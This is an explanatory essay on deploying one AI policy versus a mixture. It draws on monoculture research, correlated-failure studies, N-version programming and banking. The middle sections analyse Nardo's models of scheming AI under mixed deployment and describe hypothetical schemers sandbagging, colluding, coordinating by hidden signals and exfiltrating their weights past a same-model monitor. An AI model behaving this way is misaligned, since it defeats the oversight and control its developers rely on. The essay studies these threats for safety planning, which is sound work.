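# One Learned Policy or Many: Uniform and Diverse AI Systems in Varied Environments

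## What it means to deploy one policy or several

A trained AI system has a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action or to probabilities over possible actions. Developers usually run many copies of a system, and each running copy is called an instance. OpenAI, for example, reported running roughly 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematical problem in September 2026 (Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*). A deployment is uniform if every instance runs the same policy, and mixed if different instances run policies that behave differently. The choice matters most when the instances work in different environments, because an action that prevents an accident in one environment can cause an accident in another.

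*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines algorithmic monoculture as the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, such as hiring or lending, which is close to the uniform case. It defines algorithmic polyculture as the use of different algorithms for different decisions. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, and Hedden and Raghavan warn against concluding from a quick analogy that algorithmic monoculture is dangerous too. The danger of a single policy depends on what its copies can observe about their surroundings and on which outcomes one most wants to avoid.

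Suppose a developer deploys a thousand instances of an assistant that monitors machinery, 600 in workshops and 400 in hospitals. When a sensor gives an alarming reading, the assistant either stops the machine or leaves it running and calls a person. In a workshop the safe action is to stop the machine, because a damaged saw that keeps turning can cut off a hand. In a hospital the safe action is to leave it running, because it may be keeping a patient breathing. If the developer installs the same policy everywhere, the assistant will act correctly at 600 sites if the policy is to always stop the machine, and at 400 if it is to always leave it running.

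### Three sources of varied behaviour

An inspector who visits these sites and finds some machines stopped and others running cannot tell from this alone how many policies the developer installed. It may be a single conditional policy, which detects what kind of site it is in and acts accordingly. It may be a single randomising policy, whose identical instances each choose at random whether to stop the machine. Or the developer may have installed several different policies, some of which always stop the machine and some of which never do.

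Biologists have had the same trouble with animals. Hammerstein, Hagen and Laubichler (2006), in *The Strategic View of Biological Agents*, discuss Pacific salmon, whose males are either hooknoses, which are large and fight, or jacks, which are small and mature early. Which form a male takes could depend on a genetic difference, an internal coin toss, or some cue about his own condition. Biologists first thought the switch was genetic, and breeding experiments seemed to support this, but later studies pointed to a cue. Males with enough fat at an early age tend to become jacks, while those without it have to feed in the ocean for another year and grow large.

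Hammerstein and colleagues describe a strategy as a map from states of information to actions, and remark that calling one "conditional" is therefore redundant. The term is used more narrowly here, following the biologist John Maynard Smith. In *Mixed strategies* (1982), a chapter of his book on evolution and games, he distinguished a true mixture of actions from a rule of the form "In situation 1, do A; in situation 2, do B". A randomising policy has no such rule for telling sites apart. In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual takes one action with probability *f* and the other with probability 1 − *f*, and inherits only *f*. A thousand individuals with the same *f* will act differently even though they are all of one type.

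Different mixes of policies can produce the same overall behaviour in response to a single alarm. The assistant has four simple policies available: stop everywhere, stop nowhere, stop only in workshops, or stop only in hospitals. If the developer distributes 250 copies of each at random, about half the machines at each kind of site will stop. The same happens with 500 copies of "stop everywhere" and 500 of "stop nowhere", or with 1,000 copies of a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to stop. Hammerstein and colleagues make this point about a contest between two animals over territory. They base it on Harold Kuhn's theorem that, for a player who remembers the whole course of play, any mixture of complete plans is equivalent to a single plan that randomises as it goes.

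The clause about memory matters in practice. Suppose each workshop has ten alarms in a year, and half the workshops have a stop-everywhere copy while the other half have a stop-nowhere copy. The first half come through unharmed and the second half face danger ten times. If every instance tosses a fresh coin at each alarm, the average is still five dangerous moments per workshop, but the chance that a given workshop escapes all ten is 1 in 1,024. Coin-tossers would reproduce the first pattern only if each tossed once and stuck to the result. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, similarly found that natural selection acts differently on a varied population of simple individuals and a uniform population of variable ones, although some theories treat the two as equivalent.

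Errors also affect a single policy that randomizes differently from a random choice between policies. Hammerstein and colleagues compare a recipe that tells the cook to toss a coin between mild and hot spicing with a coin toss between an Italian recipe and a Mexican one. In the first case, a mistake in one step spoils the seasoning, but in the second, a cook who mixes up the recipes may make a dish that is neither Italian nor Mexican.

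A developer can tell which arrangement is in use more easily than a salmon biologist can. If the developer replays an identical alarm to the same instance and the response varies, the policy is randomising. If the developer swaps instances between a workshop and a hospital, behaviour that stays with the site means the policy is conditional, while behaviour that moves with the instance suggests that the instances have different policies. Watching each instance only at its own site would not distinguish these cases.

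### How the sites can differ

Sites such as workshops and hospitals differ from one another, and each can also change over time. For example, a workshop may replace a saw that was safe to shut down suddenly with a furnace that is not. A developer can account for differences between sites by choosing which policy to install at each one, but accounting for later changes requires either a policy that detects them or someone to replace the old policy.

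Whether the system can detect the difference matters just as much. If the assistant's input indicates the kind of site, a conditional policy that identifies it correctly 95 per cent of the time will act wrongly at about 50 of the thousand sites. If the input gives no indication, the policy must stop the machine with the same probability *p* at every site. The expected number of wrong actions is then 600(1 − *p*) + 400*p*, or 600 − 200*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1, where it equals 400. A fair coin gives 500, so randomising raises the average harm here, and any case for it must rest on something else. A mixed deployment assigned to sites at random does no better, because the same formula holds with *p* as the share of always-stop copies.

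The developer may know from the customer's address what kind of site a copy will run at, even when the copy cannot detect this itself. Sending always-stop copies to the workshops and leave-it-on copies to the hospitals then brings the number of wrong actions to zero, because each copy's built-in policy carries information about its site. Hammerstein and colleagues describe a similar case in nature. When different patches of land favour different versions of a gene and few animals migrate, the version an animal has inherited is evidence of where it lives. A developer can also, more simply, state the kind of site in the assistant's instructions, so that the assistant can distinguish workshops from hospitals.

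Finally, environments differ in whether their uncertainties are shared. Suppose each of the thousand sites has a 1 per cent chance per year of an event that the policy handles badly, so that an average of 10 sites fail each year. If the risks are independent, the number of failures in a typical year is close to 10 and very unlikely to exceed 25. If the risk is shared, as when the sensor's manufacturer sends every site a faulty update on the same night, no site fails in 99 years out of 100 and all thousand fail in the other.

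Lo and Zhao treat what AI instances have in common as a risk in itself, because copies with the same weights (the numbers a network has learned) and the same infrastructure can fail at once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) shows how sharing affects a market in which the price moves each period by the average of many agents' actions and should follow the asset's true value. Independent mistakes largely cancel in the average, but correlated behaviour that fails to correct the price leaves a persistent minimum level of total error.

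Individuals that follow a conditional policy can still all act alike if they respond to the same cue. If warm weather favours daughters and every mother in a population experiences the same warm weather, they all produce daughters, and sons become scarce and valuable. Hammerstein and colleagues use this case to explain why animals may randomise even when they have good information.

### What "safer" can mean

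Two people who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about which deployment is safer, because "safer" has at least three meanings. It can mean lower expected harm, which is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It can mean a lower chance of catastrophe, which is harm severe enough that recovery is doubtful. It can also mean a less harmful worst case, however improbable that case is.

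Suppose the developer can put all its testing effort into one policy that runs a thousand sites, or split the effort between two policies that run 500 sites each. The single policy harms 10 sites in an ordinary year, but it has a hidden flaw that harms all thousand at once in one year out of a hundred. Each of the two less-tested policies harms 15 of its sites in an ordinary year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that harms all 500. The two flaws are independent, and a catastrophe is any year in which 600 or more sites are harmed.

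| Deployment | Expected sites harmed per year | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy at 1,000 sites | 19.9 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Two policies at 500 sites each | 39.7 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The uniform deployment has half the expected harm of the mixed one, and their worst cases are equally bad. The mixed deployment has a hundredth of the uniform one's chance of catastrophe, because both flaws would have to occur in the same year. That advantage depends on how catastrophe is defined. If harm to 500 sites counts, either flaw alone is enough, and the mixed deployment has a 1.99 per cent chance of catastrophe against 1 per cent for the uniform one.

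The worst case is useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, as is often the case with hidden flaws in learned policies. Otherwise it seems the crudest of the three measures, since it treats one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand alike. The average is an incomplete measure in biology too. Frank (2011), in *Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains that fitness depends on success relative to the rest of the population, so extra offspring bring diminishing returns and the variability of success matters as well as its mean.

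### Alike in what?

Real systems are alike in some respects and different in others, although in the table two policies were simply different, with independent flaws. Two assistants can share an architecture, the design of the network, but have learned from different data. They can share the data but differ in post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a general model into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples or rewards. Or they can share all their weights and differ only in the instructions the developer places before each conversation.

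That last case can be counted as one policy or two. Suppose the developer gives a thousand copies the same weights, and tells 600 of them that they are in a workshop and 400 that they are in a hospital. These could be two policies, one for each set of instructions, or one policy that depends on its instructions. The copies behave the same way however we count them, and a flaw in the weights can affect both groups.

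Systems built in similar ways do not necessarily behave alike. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether decision-makers who share components reject the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation. Even models trained on the same data can differ, because many possible models achieve low error on any training dataset, according to an Alignment Newsletter summary of work by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller, Dan Moldovan and colleagues. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites related findings that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same individual.

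The best-known argument that advanced systems will nevertheless be much alike comes from Evan Hubinger, who made it in 2020 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that training an advanced system will take vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one will be able to afford to run a great many copies, and will find it much cheaper to copy or lightly adapt that system than to train a new one for each use. Most other organisations will buy or license it for the same reason. The few that insist on their own, such as a state that distrusts a rival's system, will imitate the method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be ruinously expensive. Later systems will also be similar, because developers will build them from the first system, with its help, or at least with similar techniques. Smaller and more reckless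 developers may eventually build different systems, but Hubinger expected them to be well behind the frontier by then.

The likeness that concerned him most was in alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the aims its developer intended. If he is right, the world is unlikely to contain aligned and misaligned systems side by side, and a great deal rides on the first one. (Systems so alike might also find it easy to coordinate.)

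A commenter on the essay replied that homogeneity is not a single quantity, and that one should nearly always say what systems are "homogeneous in". The points about cost support the claim that systems will use similar algorithms, but not that they will share similar fine-tuning data, the examples developers use to adapt a model to a task. These will differ a great deal between uses. If alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, systems with a common origin could still differ in alignment. The commenter expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but attributed this to people working to make them so. Another reader described the general picture as similar learning algorithms and dissimilar trained models.

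Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough to do all the tasks its users need, fine-tuning it for one of them only selects the task and leaves whatever aims it already has unchanged. Asked whether this applied to the language models of the day, he said it would hold for a system that had become a fairly coherent optimiser, one that selects its actions in pursuit of an internal goal, but that he felt quite uncertain. If training produces a stable goal early on, later adaptation changes how a system behaves on its task but not that goal, and a thousand specialised assistants may share one hidden defect. But the workshop assistant and the hospital assistant could differ in their faults as well as their habits if aims remain as easy to change as skills.

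For a developer deciding how to deploy its own thousand instances, the part of the argument about copying is by far the strongest. It doesn't depend on predicting what competitors will do. The copies have the same weights unless the developer pays to make them different. If it pays only for different fine-tuning, it cannot assume that the copies' flaws will be independent, as they had to be for the mixed deployment to have its advantage in the table.

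## How harm grows with the number of failures

In the earlier example, the single well-tested policy did half the expected harm of the two less-tested ones. Dividing the sites between them differently could not have reversed this, because the harm simply added up, with two damaged sites counting twice as much as one. Suppose a developer has several policies, any of which could run at any site, and places them at random. Policy *i* does average harm *h*ᵢ per instance and runs a share *w*ᵢ of the instances, and the least harmful policy does *h*(best). The expected harm per instance is then

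*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*h*ₖ ≥ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ) × *h*(best) = *h*(best).

A mixture's expected harm is an average of its policies' expected harms, so it cannot be lower than that of the best single policy. This is true even if the policies fail independently, because correlation changes how failures cluster but not their average number.

A developer who prefers a mixture therefore needs one of the assumptions to fail. Copies need not be placed at random, and the harm fell to zero when always-stop copies went to workshops and leave-it-on copies to hospitals. Running several policies side by side may reveal which is best, so a small loss this year can lead to a better choice next year. An attacker may work harder to break a policy that runs everywhere, in which case *h*ᵢ rises with *w*ᵢ. Policies may also change how much harm the others do, for instance by catching their mistakes.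 Finally, the total harm may not be the sum of the harms from each failure. A hundred failures in one night can do far more than a hundred times the damage of one if there are only enough repair crews for ten, or hardly more damage than one if the first failure has already leaked the secret that mattered.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists classify public goods by how individual contributions determine the supply. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually treated the supply as the sum of the contributions. He added two other rules, under which the supply equals the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with the defence of a city. The defence may depend on the total effort put into one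 wall, the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, the height of the highest one.

Suppose three policies each run a third of the instances, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If harm is proportional to the misaligned share, the expected harm is 10 per cent of the maximum, the same as for one such policy used everywhere. The chance of a catastrophe is 27.1 per cent (1 − 0.9³) if one misaligned policy is enough to cause it, and 0.1 per cent (0.1³) if one sound policy is enough to prevent it. With one policy used everywhere, the chance is 10 per cent in both cases.

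Varian studied how much effort people choose to make when others share the benefit. He found that in the weakest-link case, systems become less reliable as the number of contributors grows, because the least willing contributor determines how reliable the whole system is. Adding policies to a deployment has a similar effect when any one of them can do all the damage, because the worst of ten policies is likely to be worse than the worst of three.

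Most real systems probably fall between these extremes, with catastrophe following once some minimum share of instances fails together. Suppose a mixture has ten policies with equal shares, each again with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. Its chance of catastrophe is 65 per cent if the minimum is 10 per cent of instances, 26 per cent if the minimum is 20 per cent, 7 per cent if it is 30 per cent, and 1.3 per cent if it is 40 per cent. A single policy has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe whatever the minimum. So in this case the mixture is safer if the system can survive losing a fifth of its instances, and more dangerous if it can't.

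### Nardo's case for mixing

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* (Cleo Nardo, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to scheming, in which a model behaves as its developers want while secretly pursuing other aims. It examines whether a developer that has many models, and doesn't fully trust any of them, should run copies of the most trusted one or a variety.

Copies of one model share their aims. Nardo quotes Buck Shlegeris, who researches how to control untrusted AI systems, on how this differs from ordinary corporate security. A large company can assume that perhaps one employee in a hundred is a spy, but with copies of a single model, probably either all are scheming or none are. Deploying only the most trusted model therefore gives the best chance that no instance is scheming, while deploying a mix of models gives the best chance that at least some are not.

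The harm function determines which chance matters more. It gives the probability of catastrophe for each possible share of scheming instances, and Nardo calls it the danger function. The function is convex if each additional schemer adds more danger than the one before, in which case a developer should fear a deployment made up almost entirely of schemers. It is concave if each additional schemer adds less, so that the first few add most of the danger. It is linear if danger is proportional to the share of schemers, as when one randomly chosen instance makes a single critical decision.

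Nardo's final premise is that danger is convex, because an honest minority can do more to prevent a catastrophe than a scheming minority can do to cause one. An honest model could report a conspiracy, expose the signals schemers use to coordinate, or point out flaws they have hidden in code. It could also reveal abilities that other models of its generation are hiding, by doing its best on a test. If two models accused each other, the developer would know that at least one was lying. Nardo acknowledges that a few schemers might manage leaks, sabotage or coercion without help, and regards some of these as serious, but hopes that ordinary security measures can contain them.

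Both lists describe possible mechanisms, and Nardo gives no measurements of how often either kind would succeed. An honest model's warning helps only if somebody believes it and acts in time, whereas a leak needs nobody's cooperation. Convexity is therefore more plausible for a slow plot that needs many participants than for a single quick, irreversible act, and the same deployment may face both.

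### The ten-type model

Nardo illustrates the argument with ten types of model, one relatively trusted and nine more suspicious. There is a 20 per cent chance that every type schemes and a 20 per cent chance that none does. In the remaining 60 per cent of cases, whether each type schemes is independent of the others, with a probability of 10 per cent for the trusted type and 20 per cent for each suspicious one. If a share *s* of the instances is scheming, the probability of catastrophe is *s*^η, which is convex in *s* when η is above 1, linear when η is 1 and concave when η is below 1.

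A uniform deployment of the trusted type carries a total risk of 26 per cent. The state in which everything schemes contributes 20 percentage points, and the state in which nothing schemes contributes none. In the mixed state the trusted type schemes one time in ten, which adds 10 per cent of 60, or 6 points. The total does not depend on η, because the scheming share is always 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power leaves it unchanged.

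At η = 5, Nardo finds that the best mixture gives about 19 per cent of instances to the trusted type and 9 per cent to each of the others. The average scheming share in the mixed state is then 0.19 × 10 + 0.81 × 20, or 18.1 per cent. That is higher than the uniform deployment's 10 per cent, but 0.18 raised to the fifth power is only about 0.0002. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from the rare occasions when many types scheme at once, and the mixed state adds only 0.14 of a point to the unavoidable 20. The results are very different if η changes and the mixture stays the same.

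| η | Harm function | Uniform deployment | Mixed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Strongly convex | 26% | 20.1% |
| 2 | Convex | 26% | 22.9% |
| 1 | Linear | 26% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | Concave | 26% | 43.1% |

The linear row repeats the additivity result. The suspicious types are twice as likely to scheme in the mixed state, so including them raises the average with no offsetting benefit. This mixture breaks even only at an η of about 1.4. With η closer to 1, a developer would have to use far fewer of the suspicious types for mixing to be worthwhile. But the exact shares matter little when harm is strongly convex. At η = 5, giving each of the ten types a tenth of the instances also yields 20.1 per cent.

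Mixing raises risk more when harm is concave than it lowers risk when harm is convex. If the developer is unsure whether η is 5 or 0.5, the mixture in the table has the lower overall risk only if the developer is at least 75 per cent confident in the convex case. Nardo thinks harm is more likely than not to be convex, but under these assumptions that alone would not be enough to favour mixing.

The two chances that Nardo started with show why. Across all three states, the chance that no instance schemes is 74 per cent for the uniform deployment and 27 per cent for the mixture. The chance that at least some instances are honest is 74 per cent for the uniform deployment and almost exactly 80 per cent for the mixture. By choosing the mixture, the developer accepts a much greater chance that some instances scheme in exchange for reducing the chance that all of them do by 6 points.

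Researchers at King's College London argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and that an ecosystem of different systems which balance and correct one another may be a better goal (King's College London, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, 2026). But if every type of system has some chance of being misaligned, a deployment with more types is more likely to contain a misaligned one, so the argument depends on whether the others can correct it.

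### The risk that mixing cannot remove

Even the best mixture leaves the 20 per cent risk that every type is scheming, because no choice of shares changes the outcome in that state. Mixing can reduce only the other 6 percentage points of risk, and at η = 5 it removes nearly all of them. If the chance that every type schemes were 90 per cent, and the other two states had 5 per cent each, the uniform deployment would have a 90.5 per cent risk and no mixture could lower it below 90 per cent.

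Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, hold something close to this view. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that having a thousand AIs doesn't help if they all want slightly different strange things. Some of them would need to care about people in the right way, and Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods come nowhere near achieving that even one time in ten. They allow that if one in ten did care, those AIs might strike a bargain that secured people perhaps a tenth of the universe. Even this concession implies a harm function closer to linear than convex, since a tenth of the AIs being good saves only a tenth of what is at stake.

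### Nardo's revised model

Nardo (2026), in *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment*, replaced the 2025 essay with a more general treatment. All the models now come from a shared training process, which has a probability *p* of producing schemers. Each model then departs from the shared result with probability ε, independently of the others. If the process produces schemers, a departing model is honest, and if the process produces honest models, a departing one schemes. With a large number of models, the scheming share will be close to 1 − ε in the bad case and ε in the good one. If *c* is the probability of catastrophe when every model schemes, the overall risk is

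*pc*(1 − ε)^η + (1 − *p*)*c*ε^η.

A developer can reduce the risk by lowering *p* (better alignment), lowering *c* (better protection against a deployment made up entirely of schemers), or raising η. Raising η, which Nardo calls mixed control, means arranging the work so that even a few honest models greatly reduce the risk. For example, the developer can give several models the same task when a correct answer is easy to check. One honest model is then enough, although the developer pays for all of them.

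Raising ε, which makes the models more independent, does not always help. Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, *c* is 1 and η is 2. The risk is 20 per cent when all models are alike (ε = 0) and falls to a minimum of 16 per cent at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.5 it is 25 per cent, worse than with no variety at all. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best level for a convex harm function when *p* is below one half:

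ε/(1 − ε) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/(η − 1)).

Under these assumptions, variety becomes harmful past that point because it makes each model more likely to scheme, even though it also makes failures less correlated. A departure can stop a model from scheming when the training process is bad, but it can also cause scheming when the process is good, which is the case four times out of five. An individual model's chance of scheming is *p* + ε(1 − 2*p*), which rises from 20 per cent at ε = 0 to 32 per cent at ε = 0.2 and 50 per cent at ε = 0.5.

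Suppose the average share of instances that scheme stays at 20 per cent, so that only the spread of failures varies. If either all instances scheme or none do, the risk is 20 per cent for every η. If exactly a fifth of the instances always scheme, the risk is 0.2^η, which is 4 per cent at η = 2 and 45 per cent at η = 0.5. Spreading failures out always lowers the risk when the harm function is convex (η > 1) and always raises it when the function is concave (η < 1), a result known as Jensen's inequality.

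Nardo says that any diversification hurts when harm is concave, but the formula supports this only if *p* is at most one half. With *p* = 0.8, *c* = 1 and η = 0.5, the risk falls from 80 per cent when all models are alike to 71 per cent at ε = 0.5. The training process is so likely to be bad in this case that departing from it improves the average model enough to outweigh the effect of concave harm.

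The revised model also has no state in which every AI model schemes, unless ε is zero. With *p* at 20 per cent and η at 5, the best level of variety is about ε = 0.41, which cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. This benefit is far larger than in the ten-type model because of the assumption that 41 per cent of the AI models would turn out honest even when their common training process produces schemers. If Hubinger is right that later fine-tuning leaves a system's aims unchanged, AI models that share their early training would have an ε close to zero. How much real AI models differ from one another is an empirical question, and the revised and ten-type models lead to such different conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about it.

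### Does half the share carry half the danger?

A commenter on *The Case for Mixed Deployment* agreed with the recommendation but doubted the reason for it. The commenter compared two situations. In the first, the instances are either all aligned or all misaligned, with equal probability. In the second, an aligned model takes a random half of the actions and a misaligned model takes the rest. The misaligned model tries to smuggle out a copy of its weights while another copy of the same model monitors for this. If it succeeds 30 per cent of the time when it runs everything, the risk in the first situation is 15 per cent. The mixture is therefore safer only if replacing half the misaligned instances more than halves that 30 per cent risk.

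The commenter saw two ways this might happen. The misaligned model would have half as many opportunities, and an aligned model would watch it instead of a copy of itself. The commenter thought the first effect was very small. Two researchers who had worked on such monitoring believed that doubling the length of a deployment would barely change its safety if the proportion of human checking stayed the same. The second effect is probably larger, but the commenter wasn't confident that it would halve the risk.

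If the mixture had a risk of 25 per cent, the harm function between these two points would have an η of about 0.26, which is strongly concave. A risk of 10 per cent would give an η of about 1.6, which is convex. An attacker who needs only one success among thousands of attempts loses little when half the attempts disappear, so honest instances doing other work may not make harm convex unless they can also interfere with the attack.

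The commenter nevertheless favoured mixed deployments because a developer can choose which model does what. The least suspicious model could take the actions while a different one watches. A misaligned watcher probably can't do much damage if the acting model is aligned, and an aligned watcher will try to stop an acting model that is misaligned. In the ten-type model, suppose the trusted type does all the work, one suspicious type watches it, and an honest watcher catches everything. Catastrophe in the mixed state then requires both to scheme, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. The total risk is 21.2 per cent, so two policies are enough to get most of the benefit of the ten-way mixture.

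This exposes a weakness in any harm function that depends only on the misaligned share. Ten schemers that watch other models may be less dangerous than one that controls every machine. The arrangement also fails if the two models cooperate, and another commenter asked what would happen if scheming models shared a bias and colluded. In the modelling, Nardo assumes that schemers of different types are just as dangerous together as schemers of the same type, and considers this cautious because different models may have conflicting aims and find it harder to coordinate.

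The first commenter proposed an experiment to settle the matter. A team of defenders would receive two capable models without being told whether each was aligned or misaligned. The team would use them to solve programming problems, trying not to let through any deliberately planted flaws, and could switch models whenever one looked suspicious. The experimenters would measure how safe the team could be while still getting the work done. Nardo's 2026 essay still presents convexity as an expectation and offers no experiment of this kind.

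### Banks that became alike

Banks have faced a version of this problem for much longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues built a model of bank failure, which the Harvard Gazette described in *A plan for better banking* (2011). They found that making each bank safer can make the whole financial system more dangerous. A careful bank spreads its money over many kinds of investment, but if every bank spreads it the same way, they all fail in the same conditions.

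A dice example shows how this happens. Two banks can invest in two assets, and each asset's loss for the year is the roll of a separate die. A bank fails if its average loss is 5 or more. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each fails one time in three and both fail one time in nine. If both divide their money equally between the assets, each fails only when the dice total 10 or more, which is one time in six. But the banks now have identical investments, so both fail one time in six as well.

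Each bank has halved its own risk, but the chance of a double failure has risen by half. If two failures do exactly twice the harm of one, the identical banks are better, because they average one failure every three years instead of two failures. They are worse only if a double failure does more than eight times the harm of a single one, which means η is above 3. So if the harm function is only mildly convex, the banks are still right to reduce their own risks even though this makes them alike.

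Beale and colleagues concluded that regulators should encourage "diverse diversification", in which each bank spreads its risks but differs from its competitors in how it does so, even if this makes some banks less safe. Beale suggested basing the capital a bank must hold on how much its strategy adds to the risk of the whole system. Banks would then have a reason to differ without a central authority telling them where to invest. He also warned that more uniform global regulations could make the next crash much worse.

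The same thing could happen with the thousand machinery assistants if each site's manager chose which one to install. Every manager would sensibly choose the policy with the lowest failure rate, so all thousand sites might end up with the same one. No manager would have an incentive to accept a slightly worse policy to protect the other 999 sites. A developer who supplies all the sites can consider the harm from simultaneous failures when choosing, but an individual bank has little reason to do so.

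## Do different AI models fail on different inputs?

In the earlier table, two policies each had a 1 per cent chance per year of a flaw that harmed all their sites, and the chance of both flaws in the same year was only 0.01 per cent. Multiplying the two chances is correct only if one policy's failure doesn't change the chance of the other's. A developer might try to ensure this by having separate teams build the two policies. Software engineers had the same idea about ordinary programs, and by the mid-1980s they had a theory of why the idea falls short and an experiment that tested it.

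### Why separate development is not enough

The engineers used N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system acts on the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how well this method works when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a developer could have hired any of a large number of teams. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those teams whose program would get *x* wrong. Eckhardt and Lee call θ(*x*) the intensity of coincident errors, and we can think of it as the difficulty of *x*.

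Now the developer hires two teams at random. On a given input each program fails with probability θ(*x*), and since the teams have no contact, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². To get the failure rates in actual use, we average over the inputs that arrive, writing E for this average:

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step uses the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The term (E[θ])² is the result we would get by assuming independence. The variance of difficulty is added to this term. It is never negative and is zero only when every input is equally difficult, so the two programs fail independently only in that case.

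Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10 per cent of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 per cent of all inputs. Independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times higher. (The variance is 0.0009, and adding 0.0001 gives the same answer.)

The same numbers apply to the thousand machinery assistants. Suppose one year in ten brings unusual conditions, in which each of the two policies has a 10 per cent chance of the disastrous flaw, and other years are safe. Each policy still fails in 1 per cent of years, but the chance that both fail in the same year is now 0.1 per cent. The mixed deployment is therefore ten times less likely than the uniform one to suffer a catastrophe, compared with a hundred times less likely in the earlier table.

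Adding versions also helps less than it would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, every team's program works on about 99 per cent of inputs, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. For a majority vote to fail on less than one input in a billion, it would need five versions if failures were independent, but it needs seventeen when difficulty varies. On any input that more than half of all teams get wrong, extra versions make the vote more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee chose the distributions of difficulty in their illustrations themselves, because nobody had measured a real one.

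Their formula describes an average over teams drawn from the same pool. Two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. A developer can also draw from two different pools, by using two methods with difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, and the same algebra then gives

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for the first method are easy for the second. An assistant that watches a machine through a camera has trouble in the dark, while one that listens to it has trouble in a noisy hall, so the two might fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A second camera system built by another team would not have this advantage, because it would also have trouble in the dark.

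### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

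The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while only about 126 such inputs would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess looks even larger when counted by pairs. An average pair failed together on 13 inputs, compared with an expected average of about a third of an input under independence.

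Distance between the teams seems to have made little difference. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. Some of the shared faults were mistakes that many competent people might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but goes wrong at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled the case where they form an angle of zero but forgot the case where the angle is 180 degrees.

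Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for why about half of the faults involved more than one program. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee supposed. Or testing may catch the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones behind. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describes this as a trade-off, since debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. AI developers test their models heavily before release, so they may face the same trade-off.

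These results come from one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say they may not extend to other programs. They also don't conclude that redundancy is useless. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

The students shared a specification and some of their education. AI models can share far more, including training data, architecture and sometimes each other's outputs, so we might expect their failures to coincide more often.

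Research on algorithmic monoculture examines how shared failures affect people, who may find that every system they meet makes the same mistake about them. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study of nine commercial systems, three each for text, images and speech, using 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting studied, competing systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than the baseline predicted. When one system became more accurate, it mainly helped people whom its competitors already classified correctly.

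In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice.

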